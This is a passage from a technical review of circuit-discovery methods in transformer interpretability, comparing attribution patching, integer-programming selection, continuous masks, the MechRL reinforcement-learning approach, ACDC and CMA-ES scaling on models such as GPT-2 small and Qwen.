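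Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. If H has exactly ten heads, switching them all back on restores the full model, so any ten heads qualify. The definition is useful only if it also requires the model to do badly without H. Chowdhary and colleagues list this as a property of such sets, but their formula doesn't enforce it.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Switch off all heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and measure the drop in score. Take the heads in the most sensitive quarter of the layers as candidates.
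2. Let k be half the number of candidates. Draw ten random groups of k candidates, and score the model with each group switched on and the other candidates off.
3. If the worst group falls short of U, drop all its heads from the candidates. Otherwise halve k, but never below K.
4. Repeat until k equals K and the worst group reaches U.

The idea is that a group that can't restore the score is probably mostly unimportant heads. Removing the whole group at once is fast, and can remove a cancelling pair that greedy patching would keep. But it may also remove a few useful heads, which the algorithm never adds back. Ten samples can't confirm that every group of ten works, since a set of 30 heads has about 30 million such groups.

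The thresholds follow from the reported accuracies:

| Task | Full model | Most sensitive quarter of layers off | Accuracy that ten heads must restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

These are low targets, since guessing gives 0.50. In 20 trials per task, some heads appeared in nearly every set for grammar or for equations, while the other heads varied. Among heads that the search selected moderately often, the overlap between grammar and equations was about 20%. With a stricter cut-off it fell to about 9%, compared with 10% between equations and word problems. Chowdhary and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that related tasks share their more important heads, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence. They give no circuit sizes and no greedy baseline, so the experiment doesn't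 show whether removing groups leads to smaller circuits.

### Ranking by attribution

Testing components or connections individually takes one test for each. Attribution uses gradients to estimate all their effects at once. For a connection, or edge, from one component to another, edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the approximation

effect ≈ (sender's output on the corrupted prompt − its output on the original prompt) · gradient

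where the gradient shows how the score responds to small changes in what the receiving component gets. Patching is usually a large change, however, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The usual way to build a circuit from these estimates is to start at the output and work backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into the part already chosen. Papers also call this greedy, but unlike greedy patching, it never runs the patched model, so the estimates stay the same even if one edge makes another redundant.

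Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether better selection would help. They kept the EAP-IG scores but replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which solves

maximise Σ a(e) · x(e), with Σ x(e) ≤ k

Here a(e) is the score of edge e, x(e) is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and k is the maximum number of edges. Further conditions keep the circuit connected. The solver finds the best possible total, so no evolutionary search could do better on this objective.

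They also tried two other changes. Bootstrapping recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the data and drops edges whose scores are too uncertain. A quota reserves part of the circuit for edges that help with the task, because ranking by absolute score can include too many harmful ones.

The experiments covered six combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The two measures were the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards high performance, and the area between this curve and 1, which penalises any difference from the full model.

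On validation data, integer programming alone beat greedy selection in only five of 12 comparisons. The combinations chosen for the final test did better in eight of 12, mostly by small margins. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The largest gain was an 11% increase in the area under the curve, on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

Bootstrapping alone increased that area for all six combinations on validation data, so better scores seem to have helped more than better selection. Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming reached much higher total scores than greedy selection without a matching gain in faithfulness. They suggest that the scores don't reflect each edge's true importance well enough. An evolutionary search that optimised these scores would have the same problem. PATCHES avoids it by testing every mask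 on the patched model, which takes many forward passes.

Even exact measurements of single components can give a poor ranking. In an earlier version of MechRL, Khadka switched off each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately and ranked them by how much more this harmed the "Mary and John" task than ordinary text prediction. One of the three name movers came 138th, because backup heads took over when it was off.

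### Turning the choice into a continuous problem

Gradients can also help choose a group of components together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, look for the group whose replacement has the largest effect on some property of the model, such as gender bias. For example, they run the model on "The technician told the customer that she" and replace some components' outputs with those from the same sentence ending in "he". During the search, they mix the two outputs for each component, as Shao and colleagues do, so gradient descent can adjust all the mask values at once. A penalty pushes these values towards 0 or 1 and limits how many end up at 1. Its schedule lets the search approach the desired group size gradually and stop there.

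The baselines were a greedy search and a method that measures each component separately and keeps the top ones. In GPT-2 medium, on a data set of sentences about gender and occupations, the continuous search was 229 times faster than greedy search and 1.76 times faster than keeping the top components. Its results were nearly as good as those of greedy search and better than those from keeping the top components.

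This is a different problem from finding a small sufficient circuit. The selected components have a large joint effect while the rest of the model keeps running, which doesn't show that they could produce the behaviour alone. But the experiments support choosing components jointly. When Yan and colleagues replaced the outputs of two MLP layers in GPT-2 small at the same time, the effect sometimes differed greatly from the sum of the effects of replacing each alone.

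Yan and colleagues' result contrasts with the poor performance of trained masks on Qwen3-1.7B. One possible reason is that Tsui and colleagues trained the masks first and then cut them to a size taken from MWRL, while Yan and colleagues' method moves towards a chosen size during training, so rounding the mask values to on or off changes less. This is only a guess, since the models and goals also differ.

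### Learning how to remove edges

MechRL combines attribution with reinforcement learning. Khadka first uses EAP-IG to reduce GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges to 3,000, then trains an agent to remove as many of these as it can without losing faithfulness. Khadka trains the agent on twelve behaviours together, hoping that its skill will transfer to others.

The final comparison covers ten behaviours. The agent had trained on three of them, and for each of the other seven it received 80 extra rounds of training. Its opponents were ACDC, the greedy search that cuts one edge at a time, and the usual selection from EAP-IG scores. The table shows how many edges each method kept at a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

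| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL | Tests used by ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 11,918 |
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 | 4,383 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (only 0.89) | 19,940 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 | 4,155 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 | 6,590 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 | 3,401 |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 | not reached | 290 | 7,682 |
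| Opposite syllogisms | 155 | 2,000 | 700 | 9,782 |
| Capital cities | not reached | not reached | 650 (only 0.89) | 5,171 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 | 9,599 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for eight of the ten behaviours. For acronyms, EAP-IG found a circuit with three fewer edges than ACDC's. For capital cities, ACDC reached only 0.72, even at the best of the three thresholds Khadka tried. On the other nine behaviours, ACDC's circuits averaged 179 edges, compared with 586 for MechRL.

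EAP-IG did well when a behaviour depended on a few edges, as with pronouns and acronyms. When a behaviour was spread over more edges, it needed most of the 3,000 candidates or failed. Calculating the scores from KL divergence instead of the logit difference only changed which behaviours it failed on.

MechRL uses about 2,500 tests to produce a circuit, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But the extra training for a new behaviour adds about 40,000 tests, bringing the total to five times ACDC's. The initial training took about 600,000 tests. Khadka acknowledges that MechRL doesn't save computation and presents it as evidence that circuit discovery can be learned.

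The evidence for that narrower claim is good. For nine of the ten behaviours, the agent's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size built from the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. Between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges ranked too low to be included in those circuits, and deleting these edges lowered faithfulness in nine cases. Agents that started from scratch on a new behaviour kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges, even with 2.5 times as many rounds of training on it.

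### From heads to edges

A search over edges can find more detailed circuits, but it involves far more choices. For d choices, the covariance matrix in CMA-ES has d × d entries. The table shows how long CMA-ES would take to replace about 63% of the matrix's starting content, using Hansen's default rates, 40 candidates per generation and no negative weights:

| What the search covers | Choices | Matrix entries | Generations | Tests |
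|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression encoder | 117 | 13,689 | 680 | 27,000 |
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 24,336 | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, heads and MLP blocks | 476 | 226,576 | 11,000 | 440,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, heads and MLP blocks | 1,188 | 1.4 million | 68,000 | 2.7 million |
| GPT-2 small, edges | 32,000 | 1 billion | 49 million | 2 billion |

For hundreds of heads, storing and updating the matrix is easy, although learning useful correlations would take many more tests than PATCHES used. For 32,000 edges, the matrix would have about a billion entries, which would fit in about four gigabytes. The calculations are harder, because CMA-ES has to factorise the matrix to draw candidates, and the work grows with the cube of d. Each factorisation would take about 20 million times as much work as for 117 components, but the biggest obstacle is the number of tests.

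CMA-ES could use a diagonal matrix instead, with one variance per edge, but it would then treat edges as independent. Also, if every edge had an even chance of removal in the first generation, each component would receive about half of its inputs from a corrupted prompt, and probably hardly any candidates would work.

The number of tests grows more slowly with greedy removal, at roughly one per edge, and the method remains practical in GPT-2 small. However, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC can't handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. Attribution is much faster because it scores all edges together, but the circuits it finds are often less faithful, and it ignores how an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present.

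Bhaskar and colleagues instead train a mask over the edges by gradient descent. This accounts for combinations of edges without testing each edge individually. But like other gradient training, it can't optimise accuracy directly, and it has to round the mask values at the end.

Discarding most edges before the search, as MechRL does, makes a compute-intensive method practical but rules out any circuit that needs the discarded edges. Khadka had to leave out induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges. Even with 3,000 edges, learning a full covariance matrix would take too long, since it would require about 17 million tests by the same calculation as in the table.

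Attribution scores can also serve as a starting point without ruling out any edges. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) use EAP-IG scores this way for a method that takes more compute. An evolutionary search could likewise use each edge's score to set its initial chance of removal, instead of starting with random masks.

Another option is to run the evolutionary search on heads and MLP blocks, then use a method that needs less compute to search the edges between the selected components. Lan and colleagues used the same two steps, with a greedy search for each. Since an edge connects two components, a circuit with 40% of the components contains about 16% of the edges. In GPT-2 small, that would leave roughly 5,000 edges to search with ACDC or a trained mask.
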